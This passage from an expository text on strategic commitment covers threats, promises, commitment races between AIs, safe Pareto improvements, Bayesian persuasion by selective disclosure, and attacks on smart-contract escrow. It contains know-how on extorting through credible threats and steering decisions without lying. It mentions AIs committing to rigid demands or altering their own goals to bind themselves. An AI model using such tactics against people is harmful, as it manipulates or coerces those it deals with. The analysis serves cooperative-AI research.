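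A good mechanism removes the gain from misreporting, but people can still gain by misleading one another before they report. If A convinces B that the cluster is unreliable, B may honestly bid $50 instead of $80. The price then falls to C's bid of $60, and A's gain doubles from $20 to $40. Buyers can also mislead the designer into posting a lower price by making values look lower than they are. Later sections discuss this kind of influence, which works by choosing what others learn.

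People who know little about what they are choosing are the easiest to mislead. *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (Camara, Immorlica and Lucier, 2025) points out that standard mechanisms may give participants no reason to learn about unfamiliar options, and can even encourage them to gather the wrong information. B would have been safer testing the cluster before the auction, but the auction gave B no way to tell whether A's warning was true.

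## Commitment devices, promises and threats

Honest reports are of little use if a party can later ignore the result. Fearon's gunslingers could not make peace because neither could commit to keeping it. A commitment device prevents a party from departing from a stated course of action, or leaves it worse off if it does. Such devices would solve the gunslingers' problem, but they work just as well for extortionists who want to make their threats credible.

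### Why giving up options can help

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". The essay became chapter 2 of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Schelling recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he had the idea in graduate school and then saw it at work during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

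Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer says $16,000 is the limit, but the seller has no reason to believe this. So the buyer makes a public, enforceable bet with a third party not to pay more than $16,000, with $5,000 forfeited if the buyer does. Paying $17,000 would now cost the buyer $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth, so the seller can only take $16,000 or lose the sale. The bet made the buyer's claim true, so the buyer has not lied. Schelling noted that the seller could get around this by paying the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. The device works best if the third party is hard to reach.

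The same kind of device can back a threat or a promise. In *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, Landis and Schwartzbach (2023) describe a game in which B has a coin and may give it to A, who can then trigger a nuclear disaster that ruins both. The payoffs, with A's first, are (0, 1) if B keeps the coin and A does nothing, and (1, 0) if B hands it over. A would gain nothing by triggering the disaster, so B ignores the threat and keeps the coin. But if A installs a program that nobody can stop, which triggers the disaster unless the coin arrives, B hands over the coin and the payoffs become (1, 0).

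To turn this into a promise, suppose instead that A can use B's coin to make three. If A then returns two, the payoffs are (1, 2), and if A keeps all three, they are (3, 0). B expects A to keep them and doesn't lend, which leaves (0, 1). If A uses a program that automatically returns two coins, B lends and the outcome is (1, 2). In both games A gains by removing the option it would otherwise have chosen, but B loses a coin to the threat and gains one from the promise.

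Threats also take fewer resources to use than promises because, as *credible commitments* points out, the maker has to carry out a threat only if it fails, but has to carry out a promise if it succeeds. A promise obliges A to return two coins for every loan, but A can collect any number of coins by threatening a disaster, which it doesn't have to cause if the threat works.

### What the first committer can force

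Landis and Schwartzbach call a commitment absolute if it is irrevocable and can depend on what the other parties have committed to. A smart contract, a program on a blockchain that runs outside its author's control, can come close to this. *Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) introduced the underlying model, in which a player commits by deleting some of its own future moves from the game.

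Landis and Schwartzbach illustrate the second part of the definition with the letters in which a new British prime minister tells submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. An order to retaliate should deter an attack, but an enemy that can read the letter could bind itself beforehand to attack if the letter orders retaliation. The prime minister must then choose between provoking an attack and leaving the country defenceless. With absolute commitments, a party can punish others for binding themselves as well as for what they do.

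Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach give a procedure for finding every outcome that A can force if A commits first and B second. It starts at the possible endings and works backwards through the game:

- At an ending, the only possible outcome is that ending.
- Where A moves, A can force anything that it could force in either branch, because it can delete the other branch.
- Where B moves, A can force an outcome in one branch only if it could force something worse for B in the other.

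In the coin game, A can force either (0, 1) or disaster once B has kept the coin. Disaster is worse for B than handing the coin over, so A can force (1, 0). A can't force disaster, because B has no worse alternative to avoid. In the lending game, A can force (1, 2), since B prefers that to keeping the coin, but A can't force (3, 0).

The full procedure has one more rule, for cases where A demands that B commit itself. Suppose A and B own a harvest, and A can burn it or let B sell it. Burning it gives each of them −5. If B sells it, B can share the money, which gives A 2 and B 1, or keep it all, which gives A 0 and B 3. A cannot get 2 just by choosing whether to burn the harvest, because B would keep the money. But A can bind itself to burn the harvest unless B first binds itself to share. B prefers 1 to −5, so it agrees. In general, at any point where A moves, A can force any outcome the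 two could reach by both binding themselves, provided A can also force an outcome that is worse for B.

For larger games the calculation soon becomes hard. The table gives Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach's results.

| Commitments | What players can see | Difficulty of finding the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Two | Every earlier move | Easy: time grows with the size of the game times its number of endings |
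| Three | Every earlier move | Conjectured to be NP-complete |
| One, in a three-player game | Not every move | NP-complete, so no fast method exists unless P = NP |
| Any number | Every earlier move | PSPACE-hard, which is at least as hard and probably harder |

Landis and Schwartzbach showed that it is also PSPACE-hard in general to check whether a game is safe, meaning that commitments made in any order would leave its outcomes unchanged. This is a bigger problem for designers than for attackers, because a designer has to rule out every profitable threat and an attacker needs to find only one. They examined two published escrow contracts and found that one was open to such an attack.

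### Offers of payment that backfire

Offers of payment look safer than threats, and they can work well. Suppose each player in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier makes a binding promise to pay the other 3 for cooperating. If both cooperate, the payments cancel and each still gets 3. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 − 3 = 2, and one who cooperates with a defector gets 0 + 3 = 3. Each player does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

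Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, found that binding offers can make every equilibrium inefficient, even in a game that had an efficient one without them. In their model, everyone knows all the payoffs, contracts cost nothing and courts enforce them perfectly. The inefficiency arises because each player uses offers to steer the others to its own advantage.

*Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) illustrates this with a version of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. Each pair of payoffs lists A's first.

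| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **A goes straight** | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

The highest total payoff is 3, when A swerves and B goes straight, and neither driver would then want to change course. But A can use a promise as a threat by binding itself to pay B 20 if exactly that happens. If A swerved while B went straight, A would now get 1 − 20 = −19, which is worse than a crash. A will therefore go straight whatever B does, so B has to swerve. A gets 2 instead of 1, B gets 0 instead of 2, and A never has to pay.

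Geffner and colleagues propose a remedy in which players make their pledges in small steps. Suppose two firms can each keep an old standard or adopt a new one, with these payoffs:

| | B keeps the old | B adopts the new |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the old** | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |
| **A adopts the new** | −2, −2 | 10, −3 |

If A and B both adopt the new standard, their payoffs total 7, but A has to compensate B. With unlimited pledges, A could bind itself to pay B 3 if both keep the old standard and 1.1 if both adopt the new one. Adopting is then better for A whatever B does. B gets −1.9 if it adopts too and −2 if it refuses, so it adopts and ends up worse off than the 0 it started with.

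In the staged protocol, no player can pledge more than 1 per round, everyone sees the pledges, and the pledging continues only while all agree. In each of six rounds, A promises B another 1 if both adopt the new standard. This brings the payoffs from joint adoption to (4, 3), and both then adopt. If either deviates from this plan, the other ends the pledging, both keep the old standard, and each gets 0. The cap makes this punishment reliable because a firm that abandons the old standard alone loses 2, and no single pledge of 1 can offset that loss.

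Geffner and colleagues proved that this works for any finite game that has an equilibrium robust to small changes in the payoffs. For some cap, the protocol has an equilibrium that delivers the largest possible total payoff, split in any way that leaves everyone better off than before. Without that robustness, the protocol can fail. In one of their examples, a small pledge destroys the original equilibrium, and one player's payoff falls from 5 to 2. The theorem shows only that a good outcome is possible, and the players might still disagree over the split. Geffner and colleagues would handle this with a default such as equal shares. The cap must also cover every contract the players can sign, because B is no longer protected if A can make a large pledge somewhere else.

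### Racing to commit

Schelling observed that if commitments are absolute and everyone learns of them at once, whoever makes the first firm offer wins. He then considered parties who bargain by letter, where an offer binds its author once signed. Each may sign before the other's letter arrives, leaving them stuck with incompatible demands. A party that cannot receive messages has an advantage, because nothing the other side sends can deter it from committing.

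The Center on Long-Term Risk, a London research group, describes the same danger for AI systems in its research agenda. Two AIs could each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource before either had verified what the other had done.

For illustration, let the resource be worth 100. If neither party locks in a demand, they split it evenly. If one locks in 60, the other takes 40. If both do, they fight and get nothing. A party that thinks the other will lock in with probability p does better by locking in itself if

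60(1 − p) > 50(1 − p) + 40p,

which holds when p is below 20%. If each thinks the chance is 10%, both lock in and both get nothing. Greedier demands make this worse. With a demand for 80 that leaves the other 20, locking in pays as long as p is below 60%.

If an AI promises to drop its demand when the other AI has made an incompatible one, the other can read that promise and safely demand more. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that each AI may therefore prefer to keep its own demand fixed.

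DiGiovanni models the race as a phase before the bargaining itself. At each moment an AI can commit to a limit on how it will bargain, open or close a channel through which it learns of the other's commitments, or prepare, for instance by thinking longer. An AI that closes the channel is like Schelling's unreachable party. If Bob would make a high demand only because he expects Alice to see it and yield, Alice can discourage him by refusing to look until she is ready to commit. This is risky, because Bob may do the same. The model does not assume that the parties predict each other correctly, so both can wrongly think a clash unlikely, as in the example. It does assume that all commitments are fully credible and that neither side has private information.

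An AI that commits early to a crude demand may also permanently rule out a better arrangement that it has not yet thought of.

### Making a clash less costly

The main reply to commitment races is to try to reduce the harm when parties make incompatible demands. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how parties bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off as they would have been without it, however they would have bargained.

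*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives an example in which two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert with oil under it. Each parliament leaves the decision to a trusted representative, who can demand the desert or give way. An armed country can easily defeat an unarmed one, so both would normally arm. The table compares this with an agreement to send only their leaders.

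| | Both armed | Leaders only |
|---|---|---|
| **Both demand the desert** | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| **Only Aliceland demands it** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Only Bobbesia demands it** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **Neither demands it** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If the parliaments only banned armies, the representatives would have less to fear from a clash and might bargain differently. So each parliament, if the other does the same, also tells its representative to treat a clash as if it still cost 3. The representatives now face the same choice as before and should make the same demands, but a clash does no harm. If each would have demanded the desert a quarter of the time, the average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. If both would always have demanded it, each gains 4. The parliaments don't need to know how often their representatives would have demanded it.

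The argument assumes that representatives never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. These assumptions are mild, but the second requires a representative to try as hard to avoid a pretended loss as a real one.

A country with no harmless substitute for conflict may need other tools. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) describes a game of Chicken in which each driver loses 9 in a crash and every other outcome gives the two drivers 6 in total. The drivers write their moves on paper instead of driving. If both write "dare", they act out an outcome worth 6 and pay 24 to an outsider, leaving each with −9, as in a crash. The outsider pays in advance for the right to this money. If each driver dares one time in six, both dare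 one time in 36, so the right is worth 24/36, or two-thirds of a point, and the drivers share that payment. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested other methods on 50,000 random games of each size from three to nine options per player. Allowing payments between the players made safe Pareto improvements much more common, but it also gave the players more to argue about when choosing one.

Parties that would all gain from such an arrangement may still refuse it. In the earlier race for 60% of the resource, if both sides estimate each other's behaviour correctly, each locks in 20% of the time and gets 48 on average. If an agreement softens the fight so that each side gets 30 from it instead of nothing, and both behave as before, the average rises to 49.2. But locking in is now the better choice whenever the other side does so less than half the time. If both adjust, each locks in 50% of the time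 and the average falls to 45, lower than with no agreement. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore wants AIs whose demands do not rise because a softer fallback exists. It has two candidate definitions of this condition and has not settled on either.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) works out when each party would choose renegotiation for itself. In its model, AI assistants that can read each other's code try to schedule a meeting. One slot is worth 3 to the first assistant and 1 to the second, another is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and a third is worth 1 to each. Without agreement, both get 0. Each assistant first makes its usual demand. If the demands clash, the assistants compare the fallbacks each would accept and take one that both accept. Under the paper's assumptions, each will accept at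 least the third slot, because that slot gives the other assistant no more than it would have got by conceding.

The result requires each side to believe that the other will not bargain harder against a party willing to renegotiate. The assistants must also commit independently and be able to verify how each other's programs would have behaved in other circumstances. Real negotiators can seldom verify this. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) makes weaker assumptions and builds safe Pareto improvements from commitments that others can verify after the fact.

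### Could a device bind promises but not threats?

Commitment devices work without deceit and can reduce it. Once A can prove that it has bound itself, B has good reason to treat an unproved threat or promise as a bluff. Yet in the coin game B loses its coin without being told anything false, so a more honest A would be just as dangerous. Safe Pareto improvements do not help B keep the coin either, because they are meant only to make carrying out the threat less destructive, while leaving bargaining power, including an extortionist's, unchanged. A party can also use commitment to become more persuasive, by binding itself to a rule for what it will disclose.

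The Center on Long-Term Risk hopes for faster progress on cooperative commitments than on other kinds. To build a device that supports only cooperative commitments, a designer needs a way to distinguish them from the rest, and wording is not a reliable test. A can describe its threat as a promise to spare B in return for a coin, and the pledge of 20 in Chicken really was an offer of payment.

Looking at which options a party gives up works better. A device could let A delete only options whose loss would not hurt B. A could then give up the option to keep the three coins, but not the option to do nothing after B refuses to hand one over. The house buyer could not give up the option to pay more than $16,000. This rule sorts the simple examples correctly, but whoever enforces it must know what each party wants, and the parties have reasons to misreport that.

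The problem is avoided if a commitment takes effect only once the other party signs it. B would then accept the program that returns two coins and reject the one that triggers disaster, and the driver in Chicken would refuse the pledge of 20. Geffner and colleagues analysed a similar rule, under which any player can cancel all the pledges before play begins, and found that it makes the efficient outcomes achievable. Requiring consent would still allow penalties for breaking an agreement, because both sides sign them in advance, but it would prevent deterrence against outsiders, because no attacker would consent to a prime minister's order to retaliate.

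Geffner and colleagues thought that in most settings it is unrealistic for one party to be able to cancel another's binding contract. A consent rule covers only the devices that include it, and parties can commit themselves in many other ways. Schelling described union leaders who stir up their members before wage talks so that the leaders cannot accept less than they demand, even if they want to. He also described governments that let a legislature limit what they can agree to. An AI that can verifiably change its own goals could commit itself without anyone else's consent.

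A signature also does not prove that consent was free. In the harvest game, B willingly commits to share the money because A has already committed to burn the crop if B does not. A device that accepted only signed promises would still enforce B's extorted promise if A made the threat by some other means.

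## How commitment and proof can strengthen persuasion

People are easier to believe when they commit to a rule for what they will disclose, or when they have evidence that others can check. Both tools help honest parties agree, but they can also help someone with a stake in a decision steer the decision-maker without lying.

### Why people ignore interested advisers

Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied advice from an adviser who can neither make commitments nor prove claims in *Strategic Information Transmission*. Economists call such advice cheap talk because it is free to give, binds nobody and cannot be checked.

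Suppose a client must decide how much to spend on security. The right amount is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100,000. The adviser knows the right amount but wants the client to spend $10,000 more than that. If the client believed exact figures, the adviser would add $10,000 to each, so the client cannot believe them. The most the adviser can credibly convey is whether the right amount is above or below $30,000. The client then spends $65,000 if told it is above and $15,000 if told it is below. The cutoff is $30,000 because an adviser who knows that this is the right amount wants the client to spend $40,000, which is halfway between $15,000 and $65,000, and so has no reason to prefer either message. If the adviser wants an extra $25,000 or more, no advice is credible, and the client spends $50,000 whatever the adviser says.

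Sobel and Crawford showed that under standard assumptions advice always takes this coarse form and becomes more informative as the two parties' interests get closer.

### The prosecutor's investigation

Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) studies what happens if the adviser can commit. In its example, a prosecutor wants every defendant convicted. The prosecutor and the judge both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least 50% likely. With cheap talk, the prosecutor would call everyone guilty, so the judge would acquit everyone.

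Now suppose the law makes the prosecutor report the full result of an investigation but lets him design it, by choosing which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run. A thorough investigation would convict 30 defendants in 100. The prosecutor does better with one that catches all the guilty and also implicates some of the innocent:

| | Result points to guilt | Result clears the defendant |
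|---|---|---|
| **30 guilty defendants** | 30 | 0 |
| **70 innocent defendants** | 30 | 40 |

Half of the 60 defendants in the first column are guilty, so the judge convicts all 60. She knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation and why, and she reasons correctly.

In general, let μ be the share of defendants who are guilty and q the lowest probability of guilt at which the judge convicts. Across all defendants, the probabilities she assigns to guilt must average μ. The prosecutor does best if she assigns a probability of 0 whenever she acquits and exactly q whenever she convicts. The share P of defendants she convicts then satisfies Pq + (1 − P) × 0 = μ, so P = μ/q. In this example, P is 0.3/0.5 = 60%.

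The judge reaches the right verdict for 70 of the 100 defendants: the 30 who are guilty and the 40 whom the investigation cleared. Without an investigation, she would have acquitted everyone and also been right 70 times.

A dull prosecutor could do this as well as an eloquent one, so by the rough test used earlier, the commitment is a structural tool. But he needs to know the judge's standard. If she actually requires 60% certainty, she will convict nobody on the results of this investigation. Robertson found that the prosecutor gains even when the judge is extremely averse to convicting the innocent, but only if he does not underestimate that aversion.

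Kamenica and Gentzkow give several cases where such commitment is realistic. Major medical journals publish a randomised trial only if the researchers registered its design before enrolling patients. Tobacco companies commission outside studies of smoking. They can limit a study's precision in advance but may find its results hard to suppress. An AI company that designed its own safety test and bound itself to publish the result would be in the same position as the prosecutor.

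### Payments that replace a promise to disclose

Most advisers cannot bind themselves to a disclosure rule, because outsiders seldom see what the advisers knew and so cannot check whether they followed it. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (Geffner, 2026) shows that binding commitments to make payments can substitute for commitment to a disclosure rule.

Suppose a shopkeeper has 100 used laptops and can tell which 30 of them work. A customer gains 1 by buying a working laptop and loses 1 by buying a broken one, and the shopkeeper gains 1 from every sale. If customers can't check his claims and he can lie without penalty, nobody buys. If he signs a contract to pay a fine of 2 to an outsider whenever a customer buys a broken laptop, he recommends only the working ones and sells all 30.

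He can do better by using a lottery to decide whether the fine applies to each laptop, with a 4/7 chance that it does. Customers know the odds, but only the shopkeeper sees the results. He recommends the 30 working laptops and the 30 broken ones for which no fine applies. Half of the laptops he recommends work, so customers buy all 60, and he never pays a fine. These numbers match those in the prosecutor example. Geffner proved that, in general, if payments go only to outsiders, the best result a sender can reach with a private lottery equals the best result from committing to a disclosure rule. If the sender can also pay the receiver, the lottery does as well as a disclosure rule combined with payments for following the advice.

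The result of the draw must be hidden from customers. If they could see it, they would trust the shopkeeper only when the fine applied, and sales would fall to about 17. A privacy tool such as a secure enclave could make him more persuasive by running the draw, proving the odds and showing the result only to him.

The contract also requires someone to verify after the sale whether a laptop was broken. If only a quarter of broken laptops are discovered, the fine must be more than 4 to outweigh the gain of 1 from a sale. Better verification therefore lowers the fine needed for this kind of persuasion, as long as it comes too late to guide the customer's choice.

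Geffner also examined what happens when both sides can commit. Suppose a market is equally likely to be strong or weak. A consultant knows which it is, and a client decides whether to expand. The consultant's payoff is listed first.

| | Client expands | Client waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong market** | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |
| **Weak market** | 4, 0 | 0, 2 |

Without commitments, the client always expands. The consultant gets 4 and the client 2 on average, a total of 6. If both commit at the same time, there is an equilibrium in which each promises to pay an outsider if the client expands in a weak market. The consultant promises 5 and the client 12. The consultant then gives honest advice and the client follows it. Neither has to pay, but the consultant now averages 2 and the client 3, so the total falls to 5, lower than in any equilibrium of the original game.

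Neither the client nor the consultant can gain by dropping a promise, because both expect the client to ignore the advice if either does. If the consultant dropped its promise, the client would still be bound to pay 12, so it would wait and the consultant would get nothing. If the client dropped its promise, it would expand and average 2 instead of 3.

The order of commitment matters. Simultaneous promises could also have produced a total of 6. If the consultant commits first, the total cannot fall below 6 in this game, though in some other games this order rules out the best outcome. If the client commits first, the best outcome is always possible, but here the total could fall as low as 2.

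### When proof forces everything out

Evidence that others can check seems to leave less room for persuasion. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why sellers who can prove the quality of their goods may be unable to hide anything.

Suppose five sellers have goods worth $20, $40, $60, $80 and $100. Each can prove what their good is worth or stay silent, but cannot fake proof. If all stay silent, buyers offer the average, $60, so the sellers of the $80 and $100 goods do better by proving their value. The other three goods are worth $40 on average, so the $60 seller also provides proof. The remaining two average $30, so the $40 seller does the same. Economists call this process unravelling. It stops at the $20 seller, who gains nothing from proof, so buyers take silence to mean that a good is worth $20.

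Unravelling depends on sellers being unable to commit to silence. A prosecutor with conclusive proof in every case could commit to proving 40 defendants innocent and saying nothing about the other 60. Half of those 60 are guilty, so the judge convicts whenever the prosecutor is silent, and the prosecutor again gets 60 convictions. Commitment therefore makes communication more informative when claims can't be checked, and less informative when they can.

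Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, tested this prediction on 384 people. A computer drew a ball from an urn with two blue balls and one red. The sender earned $2 if the receiver guessed red, and the receiver earned $2 for a correct guess. Senders announced what they would say about each colour, and this plan was binding with a known probability. The table gives the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess, where 1 means receivers always guessed correctly.

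| | Plan binding 20% of the time | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claims must be true: theory** | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| **Claims must be true: observed** | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| **Claims can be false: theory** | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **Claims can be false: observed** | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

Commitment changed behavior in the predicted direction, but by less than predicted. With full commitment, a rule against false claims should have made no difference, yet it raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.68. In the published version of the paper, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022) attribute this to "commitment blindness", which leads some senders to reveal too much when claims are verifiable and too little when they are not. People may learn to use commitment better with practice or good advice, so AI negotiators might come closer to the theory.

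### Choosing among true facts

Unravelling also fails if buyers cannot tell whether a silent seller has proof. Suppose each of the five sellers has a 50% chance of having proof. Some sellers are then silent only because they have no proof, so buyers offer about $51 for goods without proof. A seller who could prove a value of $20 or $40 stays silent and gets $51.

Unravelling fails in practice too. Before the United States required nutrition labels on salad dressings, the low-fat ones carried labels but many high-fat ones did not. According to a study by Mathios that Fréchette and colleagues cite, sales of the fattest dressings fell once labels became compulsory. If unravelling had been complete, buyers would already have known which dressings were the fattest.

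Sellers with a lot of evidence can choose which part to show. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a furnace salesman who has chosen a chart, possibly an accurate one, that shows one model with the lowest lifetime cost.

*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2026) shows how far a company can get by choosing which test results to show. In its example, half of all products are good. A buyer gains 1 from a good product and loses 3 from a bad one, and so buys only if the product is at least 75% likely to be good. A company that could commit to a test and to disclosing the result would sell 67 products in 100. The company in the example makes no commitment and runs its tests in secret. It shows one result and hides the rest, and the buyer doesn't know how many tests it was able to run.

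Suppose half of companies can run one test, a quarter can run two, an eighth can run three, and so on. Good products always pass the test, and bad ones pass 20% of the time. If each product were tested only once, a product that passed would be 83% likely to be good. But a company with a bad product can keep testing until it passes or the tests run out, so a third of bad products pass at least once. The buyer allows for this and lowers the 83% to 75%, which is just high enough for the buyer to purchase. The company sells all 50 good products and about 17 bad ones, as many as it would with full commitment.

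The result requires that the company can always run at least one test and cannot fake results. If the evidence is unexpected, the buyer must also have some response that the company would like no better than its usual outcome. This last condition always holds if the company only wants to sell.

A public register of tests would not help these buyers if the company still designed the tests. The company could register a test that a third of bad products pass, and again sell 67. Buyers would benefit if someone else chose the test. If the company had to publish a single run of the 20% test, 50 good products and 10 bad ones would pass, and buyers would gain 50 − 30 = 20 instead of nothing.

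Choosing which facts to share can also destroy information without shifting anyone's beliefs on average. *Communicating with Anecdotes* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2022) models a sender who has many true observations, or anecdotes, and passes on one. A sender whose preferences differ even slightly from the receiver's tends to pick an extreme one. The receiver expects this and corrects for it, but even then an extreme observation is a poor guide to the truth.

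Suppose a politician has 1,000 honest surveys of unemployment, each with a typical error of one percentage point, and always quotes the highest. That survey will be about 3.2 points too high on average. A listener who subtracts 3.2 is left with a typical error of about 0.35 points, while the most representative survey would have left about 0.03. A source who shares the listener's aims but has only 20 surveys would leave a smaller error than the politician does, roughly a quarter of a point. Haghtalab and colleagues found that a sender able to commit would send the most representative anecdote (here, a survey), so commitment helps the listener in this case.

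### Is this manipulation?

The judge, the laptop customers and the product buyers all do exactly as well as they would with no information. They cannot do worse on average because a receiver can always ignore the sender, as *Information Bargaining* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) points out. It is not obvious that someone who understands the sender's method and loses nothing by listening is being manipulated.

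This defence depends on what the commitment device is compared with. If the prosecutor has conclusive proof but cannot commit, unravelling leads the judge to the right verdict in all 100 cases. A commitment device reduces that to 70, so it works against her interest even though everything she hears is true. If the prosecutor has only cheap talk, the device does not make her worse off, because she would have been right in 70 cases anyway. The 30 innocent defendants she convicts are worse off under either comparison.

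A sender with several targets can gain more by messaging them privately. Suppose a company with the shopkeeper's odds needs money from either of two investors, each of whom invests if the project is at least 50% likely to be sound. With public messages, it gets funding for 60 projects in 100. With private messages, it can recommend the 30 sound projects to both investors, 30 unsound ones to the first and a different 30 unsound ones to the second. Each investor still sees recommendations that are right half the time, but the company now gets funding for 90 projects. Dughmi and Xu (2016), in *Algorithmic Persuasion with No Externalities*, proved that private messages can beat public ones by a factor that grows with the size of the problem. Making all messages public would remove this advantage. But Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani (2019), in *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure*, showed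 that firms and customers can both gain when firms use personal data to choose what to show each customer.

Receivers are guaranteed not to lose only if they reason well. Suppose buyers in the testing example assume that the company ran only one test. The company can then switch to an easier test that a third of bad products pass, because a product that passes it once still seems to have a 75% chance of being good. If the company secretly repeats the test, half of the bad products pass at least once. Buyers then take 50 good products and 25 bad ones. They gain 50 from the good ones and lose 75 on the bad ones, a net loss of 25, so they would have been better off ignoring the evidence.

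Real receivers make mistakes in both directions. In a simpler version of the urn experiment, Fréchette and colleagues found that receivers guessed red only 57% of the time when the evidence favoured red, and 11% of the time when it did not. The wording of the message also affected their guesses. When the evidence was against red, they guessed red 21% of the time if the message read "red" and 5% of the time if it read "blue".

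Receivers can protect themselves by making commitments too. If the judge binds herself to convict only at 90% certainty, the prosecutor's best investigation leads to 33 convictions in every 100 cases, and about 97 of the 100 verdicts are correct. The judge must then acquit even when guilt is 60% likely and convicting would be the better choice. Lin and colleagues compare ordinary persuasion to a take-it-or-leave-it offer, in which much of the sender's power comes from moving first. They suggest that persuasion becomes a negotiation over what to disclose once receivers can also commit. Each side then has a reason to commit first, as in the races described earlier.

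## Smart contracts and automated escrow

Courts enforce most contracts, but strangers on the internet, AI agents and rival states often have no court in common. A smart contract can enforce an agreement without a court because it is a program that holds assets and pays them out according to rules in its code. It runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. Anyone can publish a smart contract without permission, and Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach note that anyone can inspect its current state, including its funds.

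Escrow is one of the simplest uses of smart contracts. An escrow agent holds the buyer's money until the goods arrive, so both sides have to trust the agent. In *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce*, Schwartzbach (2020) points out that the operators of some darknet markets (anonymous markets that often sell illegal goods) have disappeared with the money they held. A program that holds the money instead can't disappear with it, though it has other faults.

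### An escrow with two deposits

*Solving the Buyer and Seller's Dilemma* (Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari, 2018) describes an escrow for digital goods that needs no mediator. Suppose a buyer values a file at $150, the price is $100, and each side deposits $20.

1. The seller publishes a contract that states the price and the file's hash (its short fingerprint), and pays in $20.
2. The buyer pays in $120, which covers the price and the deposit.
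3. The seller encrypts the file for the buyer, signs it and sends it.
4. The buyer decrypts the file, checks its hash, and either accepts it or complains. A complaint must include the signed file.
5. If the buyer accepts, the contract pays the seller $120 and returns $20 to the buyer. If the buyer complains, the contract computes the hash itself. If the file is wrong, the buyer gets back $120 and the seller loses the deposit. If it is right, the seller gets $120 and the buyer loses the deposit.

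The table shows what each side gains or loses overall, assuming that copying the file costs the seller nothing.

| | Buyer accepts | Buyer complains | Buyer never answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seller sends the right file** | Seller +100, buyer +50 | Seller +100, buyer +30 | Seller −20, buyer +30 |
| **Seller sends a wrong file** | Seller +100, buyer −100 | Seller −20, buyer 0 | Seller −20, buyer −120 |

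The buyer does best by accepting the right file and complaining about a wrong one. The seller can work this out, and so expects to gain $100 by being honest and lose $20 by cheating. Without the contract, a seller who had no file could have taken the $100 and sent a worthless one. In theory, a deposit of any size is enough to deter cheating, and a larger one makes cheating more expensive.

The buyer must know the hash of the exact file in advance, so the design suits a known piece of software better than a report that nobody has seen. If the buyer never answers, the money stays locked in the contract forever. If the seller sends data that nobody can decrypt, the buyer has no usable evidence, and the contract destroys everything it holds. The seller loses $20 and the buyer loses $120. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari acknowledged that their analysis does not cover people who are willing to lose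 money to hurt someone else.

### A threat from outside the contract

Buyers and sellers can also publish other smart contracts that act for them, and Landis and Schwartzbach showed that this can undo the escrow's guarantee. The seller publishes a program that will send a wrong file unless the buyer first publishes a program that commits it to complain whichever file arrives. If the buyer refuses, it gets a wrong file, complains and recovers its money, ending with $0. The buyer therefore complies, because it then gets the right file and ends with $30, even after making a false complaint and losing its deposit.

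A deposit of $50 or more would defeat this version, because complying would then leave the buyer with no gain. But the seller can threaten to send unreadable data instead. With a deposit of $60, complying costs the buyer $10 overall and refusing costs $160. The seller's motive is weak, though, because the seller gets $100 with or without the attack. Landis and Schwartzbach assume that a party with nothing to gain or lose prefers to see others lose. A seller who used the threat to demand extra money would have a stronger motive.

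The other escrow they examined is Schwartzbach's, which also works for physical goods. The buyer pays the price into escrow, and the seller ships the goods. To dispute the delivery, the buyer must place a wager. The seller can then either give up, so that the buyer gets everything back, or match the wager and call in an arbiter. The winner recovers its wager and gets the price, and the loser's wager pays the arbiter.

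Let the price be $100, the wager $100, and the chance that the arbiter wrongly sides with the cheat 10%. Compared with giving up, an honest seller expects to gain 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = $80 by fighting a false dispute, while a seller who shipped nothing expects to lose $80 by fighting a true one. A buyer who disputes goods it received expects to lose 0.9 × 200 − 0.1 × 150 = $165 if the seller fights. In general, for a price x and an error rate γ, the wager λ must satisfy

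xγ/(1 − γ) < λ < x(1 − γ)/γ.

At a 10% error rate, any wager between about $11 and $900 will do. At 50%, none will.

This design resists the seller's threat. If the seller forced the buyer to dispute goods that had arrived, the arbiter might side with the buyer by mistake, so the seller would expect $80 instead of $100. The buyer also would not give in, because a false dispute would cost the buyer $165, while a seller who shipped nothing and fought the dispute would cost the buyer only $20 on average.

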